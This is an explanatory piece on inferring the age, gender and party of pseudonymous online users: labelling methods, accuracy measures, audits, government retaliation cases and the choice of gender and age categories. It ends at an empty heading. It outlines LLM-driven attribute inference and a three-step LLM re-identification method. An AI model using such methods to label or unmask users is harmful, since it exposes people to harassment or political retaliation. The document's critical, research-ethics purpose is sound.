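# Inferring age, gender and partisanship from online text: methods, errors and ethics

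## What it means to label an anonymous user

Demographic labelling of online accounts means assigning an age, gender, political party or similar attribute to the people who post from them, usually without asking them. The assigned value, called a demographic label, comes from someone other than the account's owner. Social scientists label accounts to find out whose opinions a set of posts represents, and companies do it to choose advertisements and recommendations. Many of the people labelled are pseudonymous users, commonly called anonymous, who post under a stable username with no public tie to their legal name.

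copper_kettle is an invented user of Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of topical communities called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". The user asks in r/SkincareAddiction which sunscreen doesn't sting, complains in r/RedditForGrownups about a stiff knee, compares the charging time of a Rivian electric truck with that of a friend's Tesla, and mentions queuing online to buy Taylor Swift tickets for a daughter. The user never states their age, gender or political party.

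A labeller would probably write down "woman, over 40, Democrat". The sunscreen question suggests the gender, since *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit* (Cinus, Monti and colleagues, 2025) lists r/SkincareAddiction among the communities that weigh most in predicting it. The knee and the daughter suggest the age, and so does the forum, which *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) uses as the adult end of its age scale. The truck and the singer suggest the party, since *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats on Reddit use the words "Rivian" and "Taylor Swift" disproportionately often. Each cue shifts the odds a little, but the same four comments could still come from a 36-year-old Republican father.

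### Declaration, inference and re-identification

The simplest way to label a user is to record a self-declaration, which is the user's own statement of an attribute, such as "I (44F)" for a 44-year-old woman. Self-declarations are common in r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) used text patterns to search 456,200 posts from that community and obtained an age and gender for 105,376 users, about 4% of the 2.4 million who had posted or commented there. A declaration may be false, a joke or out of date, but the user chose to make it.

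Attribute inference means concluding an attribute from indirect evidence. The resulting label may misdescribe the person or, if correct, expose something they preferred to leave out. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even lightweight models pick up traces of gender and age that writers may never have meant to leave in their Reddit comments.

Labellers often blur the difference between recording what a user has stated and inferring it from their posts. *Polarization by Default* (2026) told language models to label gender and political leaning "ONLY from explicit or strongly implied evidence in the text", and to answer "unknown" when there wasn't enough evidence. The "unknown" option is a sensible safeguard, but the model returns "female" both for a woman who said so and for someone whose posts merely suggest it, so a later reader of the dataset cannot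 tell the two apart. Recording whether each label was stated or inferred would fix this with almost no extra work.

Re-identification is a separate act that links a pseudonymous account to a named person, or to another account of the same person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this in three steps. The models extracted identity-relevant details from a user's text, searched a second database for people with similar details, and then reasoned about the best candidates to discard false matches. With full internet access, their system also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News with high precision.

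Inferred labels can help identify an anonymous user by narrowing the list of candidates. Suppose the user copper_kettle lives in a town of 100,000 people and is labeled a Democratic woman in her forties. If half the town's residents are women, an eighth are in their forties and a third are Democrats, and these attributes are independent, about 2,000 people fit all three labels. With an occupation and a make of truck as well, the list may be short enough to check by hand. A dataset of labels can therefore help someone identify users even if it contains no names.

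Linking accounts can be straightforward, though. In *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues followed the web links in Twitter users' profiles to the users' blogs and copied the gender each blogger had picked from a menu. The users had published both the link and the gender, but had not put the two side by side.

### Who attaches the labels

Academic researchers usually want to learn about groups. A public-health team that tracks attitudes to vaccines on social media wants to know whether young men and older women differ, and whether the people who post resemble the wider population. *Detection of User Demographics on Social Media* (Cesare, Grant and Nsoesie, 2017) treats missing information on age, race and gender as a main obstacle to using such data. Researchers who have that information can reweight an unrepresentative sample to match a census.

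Platforms infer the attributes of individual users to predict what each will click on next. They use these inferences to rank posts, recommend communities and sell targeted advertising. They also have evidence that outsiders lack, such as browsing records.

AI assistants are the newest systems to label anonymous users. A guess about the person typing can help an assistant tailor its answer, but it can also influence the answer when nobody asked for that. According to Agarwalla and Sayer, developers train large language models not to infer sensitive attributes. Researchers still get demographic guesses from them by asking directly, so the training does not remove the ability.

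Hostile outsiders label people to act against them. A fraudster may look for the elderly, a harasser for women, and a government for its opponents. It is unclear who belongs in this group. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, cite Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that used information from roughly 87 million Facebook accounts without explicit consent, supposedly to aim political advertisements at voters, which its clients would have called marketing. Burger and colleagues list legal investigation alongside marketing and personalization as uses for their gender classifier, but even an investigator with a good case is an adversary to the user. A method built for one of these labellers works for the others, and Cinus and colleagues concede that others could use theirs for advertising or surveillance.

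### From blog classifiers to language models

Early work used blogs because blogging sites asked bloggers for their age and gender. Researchers used these answers as ground truth, the labels treated as correct when training or testing a method. For *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues collected blogs in August 2004 and later cut them down to a balanced set of 19,320. They used the frequency of particular words in each blogger's writing to train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. The classifiers got gender right about 80% of the time and the age band, out of three, right 75 to 77% of the time.

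Those results were good, but the test was fairly easy. The average blog ran to 7,300 words, and the team had removed everyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32, whose ages were closest to the boundaries between age bands. The team also found that, of 316 words that were informative about both age and gender, all except "husband" were typical of either older bloggers and men or younger bloggers and women. A program that relies on such words may mistake an older woman for a man.

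In 2011, Burger and colleagues reported 92% accuracy in classifying the gender of about 184,000 Twitter users, but much of that accuracy came from names. The full name alone gave 89%. Tweets alone gave 75.5%, and tweets plus the screen name, which is roughly what a pseudonymous account offers, gave 81%. Labeling every user female would have given 55%.

By then the field was growing fast. Cesare and colleagues found 60 studies published from 2006 to 2016, of which 47 predicted gender, 29 predicted age and 39 used Twitter. A year later Hinds and Joinson counted 327 studies, including ones that used phone records and browsing data as well as posts. Of these, 241 covered gender and 33 covered political orientation. The total somewhat overstates the breadth of the evidence, since 105 of the gender papers came from a single series of workshops in which teams competed on the same datasets.

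Reddit profiles contain so little information that researchers needed another approach. Waller and Anderson ignored the text and looked at who comments where, across 5.1 billion comments in about 10,000 subreddits. They treated two communities as similar if the same people took part in both. They then drew a line from r/AskMen to r/AskWomen, another from r/teenagers to r/RedditForGrownups and a third from r/democrats to r/Conservative, refined each line with similar pairs, and scored every other community by its position along each line. They stressed that the scores measure "social associations, not individual characteristics". Others have since averaged the community scores into a score for each user. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024), for example, does this but warns that an "old-leaning" user is not necessarily old. Cinus and colleagues went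 back to declared labels and gathered more than 850,000 of them to train and test simpler models.

Large language models let people label users without collecting their own training data. The models have been trained on so much text about who likes what that a short prompt can elicit these associations, as Lee and colleagues showed for party. Labelling users took a corpus, ground truth and some programming skill in 2011, but in 2026 it takes only a paragraph of instructions, so far more people can do it, including those with no research question or ethics board.

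### How to read the accuracy figures

A method described as "80% accurate" can be useful or worthless, depending on how common the group is. Suppose a forum has 1,000 users, 200 of them Republicans, and a labeller correctly marks 160 of the Republicans (80%) but also wrongly marks 80 of the other 800 users. Two-thirds of the accounts marked "Republican" are then correct. In a forum of the same size with only 50 Republicans, the same rates would produce 40 correct labels and 95 wrong ones, so only about 30% would be correct.

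| | 200 Republicans in 1,000 | 50 Republicans in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans marked "Republican" | 160 | 40 |
| Others marked "Republican" | 80 | 95 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 67% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.5% |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of actual Republicans whom the labeller finds. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom the labeller wrongly marks as Republican. Precision is the share of accounts marked "Republican" that belong to Republicans. In the second forum, precision is below half, although accuracy, the share of all 1,000 users whom the labeller gets right, is slightly higher than in the first.

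The base rate, which is the share of the group that has the attribute, explains this. It is 20% in the first forum and 5% in the second. When few people have the attribute, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong labels than right ones. The base rate also sets the accuracy a classifier has to beat, since labeling nobody a Republican would be 95% accurate in the second forum. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Anthropic's Claude guessed the race of authors from single posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the panel was white. Claude recognized nearly all the white authors and did about as well as chance on every other group.

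F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Researchers often compute F1 for each category and average the results to get macro F1. Random guessing between two categories of equal size gives a macro F1 of about 0.5.

Many methods produce a score for each user, and the labeller has to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more Republicans but also wrongly labels more of the other users as Republican. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen Republican has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-Republican. Suppose two Republicans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other users score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The Republican has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.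 Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC ignores the base rate, so a method with a respectable AUC can still have the 30% precision shown in the table.

### Why party is a different kind of attribute

A user's year of birth never changes, so a labeller who knows it can work out the user's age on any date. Gender can change or fall outside the two usual categories, but for most people it stays the same for the length of a study. Partisanship is a belief that varies in strength and that campaigns try to change, as Hinds and Joinson point out. A party label based on posts from 2016 should carry that date because it describes the user's partisanship at that time.

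A party label is also hard to check, because few people state a party online and those who do tend to care most about politics. Earlier teams had reported accuracy above 90%, but they tested their methods on politicians and users who announced their politics. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) tested the standard methods on people who mentioned politics now and then without declaring a side. Only 262 of 10,000 ordinary accounts met the conditions for a reliable label, and accuracy on those was about 65%. Cohen and Ruths thought good labels were virtually impossible to obtain, with the means of the time, for people who never mention politics.

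A labeller also cannot safely infer a user's party from age and gender. American voters under 30 favoured Hillary Clinton over Donald Trump by 58% to 28% in 2016, yet Waller and Anderson found that Reddit communities that skewed younger leaned right and those that skewed older leaned left.

A party label can also expose a user to retaliation from an employer, a relative or a government for their political opinions. Age and gender labels can do harm too, for example by exposing women to harassment, but they don't reveal what a person thinks. EU law accordingly protects political opinions more strictly than age or gender. Someone who wants to retaliate is unlikely to check whether the label is correct, so the Republican father whom a labeller marked as a Democrat would face the same treatment as an actual Democrat.

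## Deciding whether individual labels are needed

Labelling someone's age, gender or party exposes them to risks they did not choose, so the labeller needs a good reason. The usual reasons are to correct an unrepresentative sample, to compare the health or knowledge of different groups, and to detect systems that treat some groups worse than others. These are real benefits, but several require only statistics for each group, not a lasting label on each person.

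### Correcting samples and comparing groups

People who post online are not a random sample of the public. O'Connor, Golder and colleagues (2024) note in *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* that Twitter has proportionally more people under 30 and fewer over 65 than the US population. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting, which means counting the under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose a forum has 800 users under 40, 60% of whom support a vaccine mandate, and 200 older users, 80% of whom support it. Support across the forum is 64%. If the adult population is split evenly at age 40, the reweighted estimate is 70%.

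The calculation requires linking each user's age to their opinion, and the ages have to be mostly right. If a labeller mislabels a fifth of each age group, the "older" group will contain 160 older users and 160 younger ones. The reweighted estimate falls to about 66%, most of the way back to the uncorrected figure. Even perfect labels won't fix the estimate if the young people who post hold different opinions from those who don't.

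Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, used reweighting to run an election poll without asking anyone a question. OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred each user's most likely demographic categories and vote from their profile and posts on X, formerly Twitter. A statistical model then adjusted the results to match each state's population. To avoid polling only people who talk about politics, Cerina found half the users through political search terms and half through trending topics. The final poll, in October 2024, covered 1,054 users. It predicted the correct winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.) and gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning the presidency.

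That record is less impressive than it sounds, because only six states switched parties between 2020 and 2024. A forecaster who copied the 2020 map would have got 45 right. The better evidence is that the poll had lower state-level bias than most established pollsters. Neither result shows that the individual labels were correct, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The poll also required guessing how each of about a thousand people would vote, which is among the most sensitive labels a researcher can create.

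In health research, the argument for labels is that illness and treatment differ between groups. O'Connor and colleagues note that acute coronary syndrome presents differently in women and men, and that COVID-19 presents differently by age. Researchers who collect reports of drug side effects from posts could miss a side effect that mostly affects older women if they can't tell who is posting. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) add in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* that public-health work based on such data could worsen existing inequalities if researchers don't know whom the data represent.

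Researchers also want to know who is missing out on new sources of information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the chatbot's growth, including whether women were catching up with men in using it. The researchers classified users' first names as typically masculine or feminine using several datasets, including the US government's annual lists of popular baby names. Roughly 80% of weekly users had masculine names in early 2023, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Among users with classifiable names, 37% had feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

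A first name is weak evidence of one person's gender. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. But many such errors cancel out in an estimate of the share of women among millions of users, and misread names alone are unlikely to produce a rise of 15 percentage points. The mix of names may have changed too, since use grew fastest in the poorest countries, whose names American lists cover less well. The percentages also leave out everyone whose name the researchers could not classify. It is therefore safer to conclude that the gap narrowed a great deal than that women are now the majority. The researchers needed only the share of women, so they had no reason to keep a gender for any individual user.

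### Auditing for discrimination

To check whether a system treats women worse than men, an auditor has to know, at least roughly, which users are women. This is true even if the system isn't given gender as an input, because it may still respond to cues that correlate with gender, such as hobbies or word choice. The auditor can only find out by comparing the results for women and men.

Airbnb measures how often guests of different races succeed in booking after they click "Reserve". It took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's race from their first name and profile photo (Fortune, 2022). Guests it perceived as Black succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests it perceived as white. Airbnb then let more guests book instantly, without a host's approval, and made pending requests more prominent to hosts. By 2023 the rates were 94.8%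 and 96.2%, so the gap had narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4 (Airbnb, *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*, 2024).

Perceived race makes sense to measure here, even where it differs from how guests see themselves, because hosts who discriminate are also guessing a guest's race. The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings. Black guests failed to book 46% more often than white guests in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and still failed 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Booking became easier for everyone, which shrinks the gap in percentage points even when the relative disadvantage changes little. Airbnb could not have calculated either figure without the labels.

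LinkedIn did more to protect the people it labelled. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the race of US members from surname and location, using census tables. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and the member lives in a ZIP code with three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The member then has a 75% chance of being Black. The system gives the member a weight of 0.75 in the average for Black members and 0.25 in the average for white members, rather than labelling them "Black".

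LinkedIn's fairness team holds these probabilities, and its product team holds the ranking system's results. They encrypt and combine their data so that neither team sees a named member's race and results together, and the system deletes the member-level data afterwards. An 80% probability is effectively a label while it exists, so Osoba and colleagues are a little generous in describing this as never assigning a race to anyone. The protection comes mostly from the encryption and the deletion.

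LinkedIn found low bias in both ranking systems that Osoba and colleagues report on. But the method makes this result more likely, because members whose surname and location reveal little about their group count towards every group, which pulls the measured differences towards zero. A disparity found this way is therefore more convincing than a finding of low bias.

OpenAI, Airbnb and LinkedIn all had users' names. An auditor of a pseudonymous forum would have to infer gender or race from what people write, which is more intrusive and usually less accurate. Burger and colleagues' Twitter classifier, for example, was much more accurate with full names than with tweets alone.

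### What a label adds to public posts

Labels make public posts much easier to act on, even if they only summarize what anyone could already read. An official who could never read the comments of a million users can sort a million labelled accounts by party in a few seconds.

The label may also reveal information the user never gave. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to infer Reddit users' party from comments on non-political subjects, with a macro F1 of 0.80. They tested it on users who were popular in partisan communities, so it would probably do worse on people with weaker views. Even so, someone who avoids politics online can be given a party label and may never learn of it.

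Labels can also outlast the project they were made for. Osoba and colleagues warn of function creep, in which people use a dataset built to measure fairness for discriminatory or other unintended purposes. They argue that the danger grows with the amount of sensitive data and the time an organization keeps it. If a researcher labels users by party for a study of vaccine attitudes and then leaves the file on a university server, anyone who later obtains it has a list of Democrats and Republicans that they could use for something else.

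### Documented and feared retaliation

The best-documented recent case of a government acting on such a list is from the United States. On September 30, 2025, after a two-week trial, a federal court found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and faculty who took part in pro-Palestinian protest. The court also found that the policy was meant to chill such speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization that supported the plaintiffs.

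The trial also showed how officials chose their targets. A senior official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) testified about a team the agency set up to investigate student protesters. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the team relied mainly on Canary Mission, a private website that lists people whose speech it considers anti-Israel. The team started from 5,000 names on the site and quickly compiled about 200 reports. Government letters recommending action then largely repeated the reports' unverified allegations, according to documents the institute describes.

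In January 2026 Judge William Young declared the policy unconstitutional. *Noem, Rubio Slammed for 'Breathtaking' Free Speech Plot* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he declined to issue a broad injunction. The case establishes that a government used political labels made by someone else, with little checking, to decide whom to investigate and deport. It is not evidence that software inferred anyone's views, since Canary Mission listed named people and covered what they did on campus as well as online.

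There is less evidence about AI. In March 2025 senior State Department officials told Axios (2025), in *Scoop*, about a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders to find those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the department had revoked at least 300 visas by late May. But officials were reluctant to say how they might use AI on applicants' posts, according to the news agency JNS, and it is not publicly known how many revocations began with a model's output.

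In a directive of March 25, 2025, US officials also ordered staff to judge visa applicants' attitudes from their social media posts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Besides support for terrorism, the directive covers attitudes towards US citizens and culture, including "government, institutions, or founding principles". It instructs consular officers to consider and deny such cases. Officers who follow it are inferring political views from posts, although the government presents this as security screening. A mistaken inference can lead them to deny a visa.

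Other claims are still before the courts. Three labour unions, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the government in October 2025. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to monitor the viewpoints of noncitizens lawfully in the country. The government argued that the unions lacked standing, the right to bring the case, as Law360 (2026) reported. A federal judge allowed the suit to go forward on October 1, 2026, according to EFF (2026), but that ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

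Schwenk (2025) reported in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* that ICE has also bought AI software for monitoring social media from Zignal Labs. The purchase shows that the agency can monitor posts at scale, but not that it has labelled anyone's politics.

Some of the most frequently mentioned dangers are still hypothetical. Lee and colleagues warn that language models could make it easy to aim tailored political messages at millions of people. An employer could check which party a pseudonymous applicant supports, or a harasser could collect a list of opponents. None of the cases above shows that anyone punished a pseudonymous user over a party that software had inferred. But ICE's use of Canary Mission shows that officials will act on labels that others made, and language models have made such labels easy to produce.

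### Asking people and other alternatives

Asking users their age or party usually gives a more accurate label than inferring it, and it lets them refuse. But most people don't answer. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, and Osoba and colleagues say those who answered differ systematically from those who didn't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected results showed only the right direction of bias, not a reliable size.

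A low response rate can make even a large survey unreliable. If a researcher messages 1,000 randomly chosen users, 250 reply and 60% of those are women, the true share of women could be anywhere between 15% and 90%, depending on who didn't reply. The error will usually be much smaller than that range allows, but the researcher can't tell how small from the replies alone. If nearly everyone replied, 400 users would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points. A researcher who only needs to know a share may therefore learn more by persuading a few hundred people to answer than by labelling a hundred thousand.

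A researcher can also start from a survey in which respondents state their age, gender and party and then choose whether to let the researcher collect their posts. This produces good labels, obtained with permission, and the initial sample can be representative. But recruitment costs money, many respondents have no account on the platform, and others refuse. Pseudonymous users also have to reveal their usernames to someone who may know their real names, so the researcher has to guard the link between the two at least as carefully as the labels.

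In data donation, people download their own records from a platform and give the researcher a copy. The records can include data that outsiders never see, such as the donors' searches or the posts the platform showed them. Donating takes effort, so the donors are likely to be few and unusually interested in the research. Their files may contain messages from other people who did not agree to share them.

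Group-level estimates avoid attaching a lasting label to anyone. Waller and Anderson's community scores can show that a forum leans old without identifying which of its users are old. But such a score doesn't connect a person's age to what that person does. If older-leaning forums are more hostile to vaccines, the hostility might still come from their younger members. Group estimates can also be far off when the method makes more mistakes in one direction than the other.

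| Method | Cost | Coverage | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a label for each user | Low | Nearly everyone who posts enough | Stereotyped or outdated cues |
| Asking users | Low to moderate | Those who reply | Who chooses to reply |
| Survey linked to accounts | High | Respondents who have an account and agree | Who agrees to the link |
| Data donation | High | Usually a small group of volunteers | Who makes the effort |
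| Group-level estimate | Low | The whole group | Errors that don't cancel out |

### Making the decision

A labeller can settle most cases by working through four steps before collecting anything.

1. Write down the question and the figure that would answer it. "Has this forum turned against the vaccine?" needs no demographic labels at all. "Have its older users turned against it?" needs age, but not gender or party, so the labeller should leave those out.

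2. Check whether a group estimate would supply the figure. OpenAI's question about the share of women among its users needed nothing more. Whether moderators delete women's comments more often than men's is harder, because the answer depends on connecting gender to what happened to each comment. Temporary probabilities like LinkedIn's may still be enough.

3. If the question does need individual labels, find out whether the researcher could ask people instead. A study of hostile replies to women may need a few hundred women who agree to take part, not every woman on Reddit. If only unusual people would agree, the researcher has to weigh a biased sample against labels that nobody consented to. Inference is easier to defend for a broad age band than for a party, because a leaked party label can do more damage.

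4. Decide what will happen to the labels, including who may see them and on what date someone will delete them. An audit can usually keep the averages and discard the rest. A researcher who expects to share the full file, or who could not refuse a government that demanded it, should assume that the labels will reach people with other purposes. If that would be dangerous for the users, the researcher should change the question or drop the study.

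## Choosing the categories for age, gender and party

Once a labeller has decided that a study needs individual labels, they must choose which values a label can take. If the only genders available are "male" and "female" and copper_kettle is non-binary, meaning not simply a man or a woman, the label will be wrong however good the software is. A label will also be wrong if it forces a Canadian to be either a Democrat or a Republican. Accuracy tests won't reveal these mistakes if the labeller has left such people out of the test data. Choosing categories is therefore an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because it determines in advance whom the labels will misdescribe.

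Researchers call the underlying question construct validity: whether a label measures the attribute that people will take it to mean.

### What a gender label measures

The label "female" can refer to sex, gender identity or gendered style. Sex refers to biological traits such as chromosomes and anatomy. Gender identity is the gender a person knows themselves to be. Gendered style is behaviour that people associate with women or men, including ways of writing. Sex and gender identity match for most people but not for transgender people, and anyone's style may differ from both. Unless writers state their sex or gender identity, their posts are direct evidence only of style.

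Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, examined well-known studies of gender and language and found that hardly any defined "gender". Larson asks researchers to define it, use it only where the research question requires it, explain how they assigned it, and take care when asking people for their gender. Progress has been slow. According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), relatively few papers on gender bias in language technology go beyond the everyday view of gender, and those that do are mostly about bias against LGBTQ people.

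In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) give strong evidence that writing style does not always match gender. They assigned a gender to each of 14,464 American Twitter users based on first name, and trained a classifier that predicted it from the user's words with 88% accuracy. They then clustered the users by vocabulary alone. Most clusters leaned strongly towards men or women, but clusters that leaned towards the same gender differed in style. Women overall used fewer dictionary words than men, yet the cluster with the highest share of women (90%) used more of them than men did. The study also found 1,242 men who wrote like the members of mostly female clusters, and 1,052 women who wrote like those of mostly male ones.

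These people differed from other users in whom they talked to. Among the tenth of women whose writing the classifier rated most typically female, 77% of regular contacts were women, compared with 40% among the tenth it rated least typical. The classifier was partly picking up the gender of users' contacts. A more recent Reddit classifier, described in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), also made systematic errors, mislabelling younger women more often than older ones.

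Bamman and colleagues conclude that two categories may be adequate for predicting gender, but that a researcher who starts from them and then describes how men and women write can find only evidence for the binary, which they call "a house of mirrors". Their own study partly has the same problem. It shows how varied men and women are, but they couldn't identify anyone who is neither because first names gave them only two genders to work with.

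### The case against binary labels

Misgendering means referring to someone with gendered terms that don't match their gender. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, cites research linking being misgendered to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma. Keyes read 58 papers on software that recognizes gender from faces and found that 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as a physical trait. Software that reads posts doesn't look at bodies, so the 60% figure has no direct equivalent there. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covered 304 papers and found that they, too, predominantly distinguish only two genders.

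Keyes argues that errors which fall mainly on one group amount to discrimination, even though every classifier makes mistakes and transgender people are a small part of the population. This is especially so when the same group meets the same error in bathrooms, clinics and official documents. Keyes also argues that adding transgender people to the training data wouldn't help, because each person is the authority on their own gender and a system that assigns one without consent contradicts that.

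This objection applies to every inferred gender, including the correct ones. It is persuasive when the label is supposed to state who someone is, as when an app addresses a user as "sir", but weaker when the label only records how other people are likely to see the user. A wrong label also hurts a person less if it is averaged with others and then discarded than if they have to read it. But even then, non-binary people are missing from the results, so nobody learns whether, for example, moderators treat them worse.

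### Whether the usual defence holds

Researchers who use two gender categories usually justify this by saying that too few non-binary people declare their gender. Cinus and colleagues give this reason but concede that binary categories may make minorities less visible. They searched for patterns such as "F27" and "20M". A user who writes "27NB" matches neither example, so the search itself may have caused some of the shortage.

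There may well be enough non-binary users to train a classifier that includes them. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, searched millions of posts for a much longer list of gender terms. Of the posts that disclosed a gender, 5–8% described the writer as transgender and 1–2% as non-binary. These are shares of posts rather than people, and someone who spells out their gender may be more likely to be transgender than someone who types "27F". Still, if 1% of the roughly 400,000 users whose gender Cinus and colleagues collected were non-binary, that would be 4,000 people. Cinus and colleagues found that about 1,000 labelled users were enough to train a useful two-way classifier. In some places non-binary users are easy to find. *Interact and React* (2025), a study of contributors to a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub,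 found 566 who declared a non-binary gender in their profiles, more than the number of women it identified from profiles.

A classifier with a third category would still work badly, because so few users are non-binary. If 100 of 10,000 users are non-binary, the error rates in the earlier Republican example would produce 80 correct non-binary labels and 990 wrong ones. This scarcity is a good reason not to infer that someone is non-binary, but researchers can still include people who have said that they are, since recording a declaration requires no training data.

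The other defence is that comparing men with women can reveal discrimination. It can, and Larson accepts checks for bias as a legitimate use of gender. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), a study of a site where programmers answer each other's questions, makes the case well. It uses binary labels to approximate the gender that a typical user would perceive from a name and country. A biased reader acts on that impression, just as a biased Airbnb host acts on the race they perceive.

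But the argument depends on readers seeing a name that suggests a gender. Someone who reads one comment by copper_kettle may form no impression of the user's gender, while software that has processed 500 of the user's comments will return a gender label, which doesn't measure what readers perceived. The Stack Overflow study also drops the word "perceived" after defining it, for brevity, so anyone who skips to the results will see only "gender". A column headed "perceived gender" would prevent this.

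### Dropping people, marking them unknown and reporting them

Researchers often drop people who don't fit their categories, which can change the results. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) inferred scientists' genders from first names. It excluded people with the most common Chinese and Korean surnames, because the software handles their first names poorly, and then everyone else whose gender remained undetermined. If a paper had two male authors and one of undetermined gender, the study kept the paper and dropped the third author, so it could count a mixed team as all male. Excluding non-binary people from training data also doesn't protect them later, because a binary classifier run on a whole forum will still label them as male or female.

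An "unknown" value avoids forcing a guess, but it can group very different people together. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, labelled about 13,000 Reddit users as female, male or unknown, and about 58% were unknown. They acknowledge that their method excludes a range of non-binary, transgender and gender-fluid people. Users also don't conceal their gender at random. According to *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, users may choose pseudonyms that don't reflect their gender, given how common gender-based harassment is. If women do this more than men, women will be overrepresented in the "unknown" group, and the women who remain visible may be those who have met the least hostility.

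It is better to keep "not stated" separate from "stated, and neither man nor woman", as *Interact and React* did, although some of its statistical tests still left out the non-binary group because it was too small. Larson warns that people may find the label "other" degrading and describes using an open text box instead, which produced eight different answers. Larson then grouped these under "Gender F" and "Gender M" and admits that the result was still a binary, though readers could see how it was produced.

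Reporting who was left out, and why, takes only a sentence or two. It stops readers from applying the result to people the study didn't cover, though it doesn't correct a biased result. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025), which compared 2.9 million Twitter users, states that it covers only the two largest gender groups in the United States, which is more accurate than implying that there are no others. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020) warns that some gender groups may be so small that even totals can expose their members. A researcher who finds two non-binary users in a small forum, for example, should report "fewer than ten".

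### Age: a number, a band or a half

Labellers store age in ways that behave differently, although it looks simpler because it is a number. For example, a user might have written "I'm 28" in March 2018.

| What the labeller records | Value in 2018 | In March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | 28 | Eight years out of date |
| Birth year | 1989 or 1990 | Still correct |
| Ten-year band | 25–34 | Wrong, since the user is now 36 |
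| Split at the median | "Younger" or "older" | Depends on who else is in the data |

A stated age is the most direct evidence, but the labeller also needs to know when the user stated it. *ReportAGE* (2021) accepted a tweet only if it revealed the user's exact age at the time of posting, which about a third of 11,000 tweets did. Converting the age to a birth year keeps it usable as the user gets older, though the year can be off by one because the labeller doesn't know the user's birthday.

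Age bands are easier to predict than exact ages. Cesare and colleagues found that performance generally fell as the number of age categories rose. They also point out that researchers can group exact ages later in any way but can't recover them from bands. Wide bands also hide differences in age. *What's my age?* (2018) gives the example of a band from 17 to 30, which puts an 18-year-old with a 28-year-old. But bands reveal less about people if the file leaks, so a labeller who knows which bands the study needs has good reason to discard the exact ages.

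The median split divides users into younger and older groups of similar size, which makes accuracy easy to interpret. It also works with few labels. Plepi and colleagues split their users at 28, and Cinus and colleagues split theirs at the median birth year. This method can separate two users born a year apart and group a 30-year-old with a 70-year-old. A small error in estimating age also flips the label of anyone near the boundary, and on a site with a young user base, like Reddit, many people are near it.

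In such a study, "older" means older than the study's typical user. A finding that "older users" distrust vaccines could therefore be entirely about people in their thirties, which most readers would not expect. If the question concerns retirement or legal adulthood, the labeller should set the boundary at 65 or 18 respectively, even if the groups are then unequal in size.

### Four things called party

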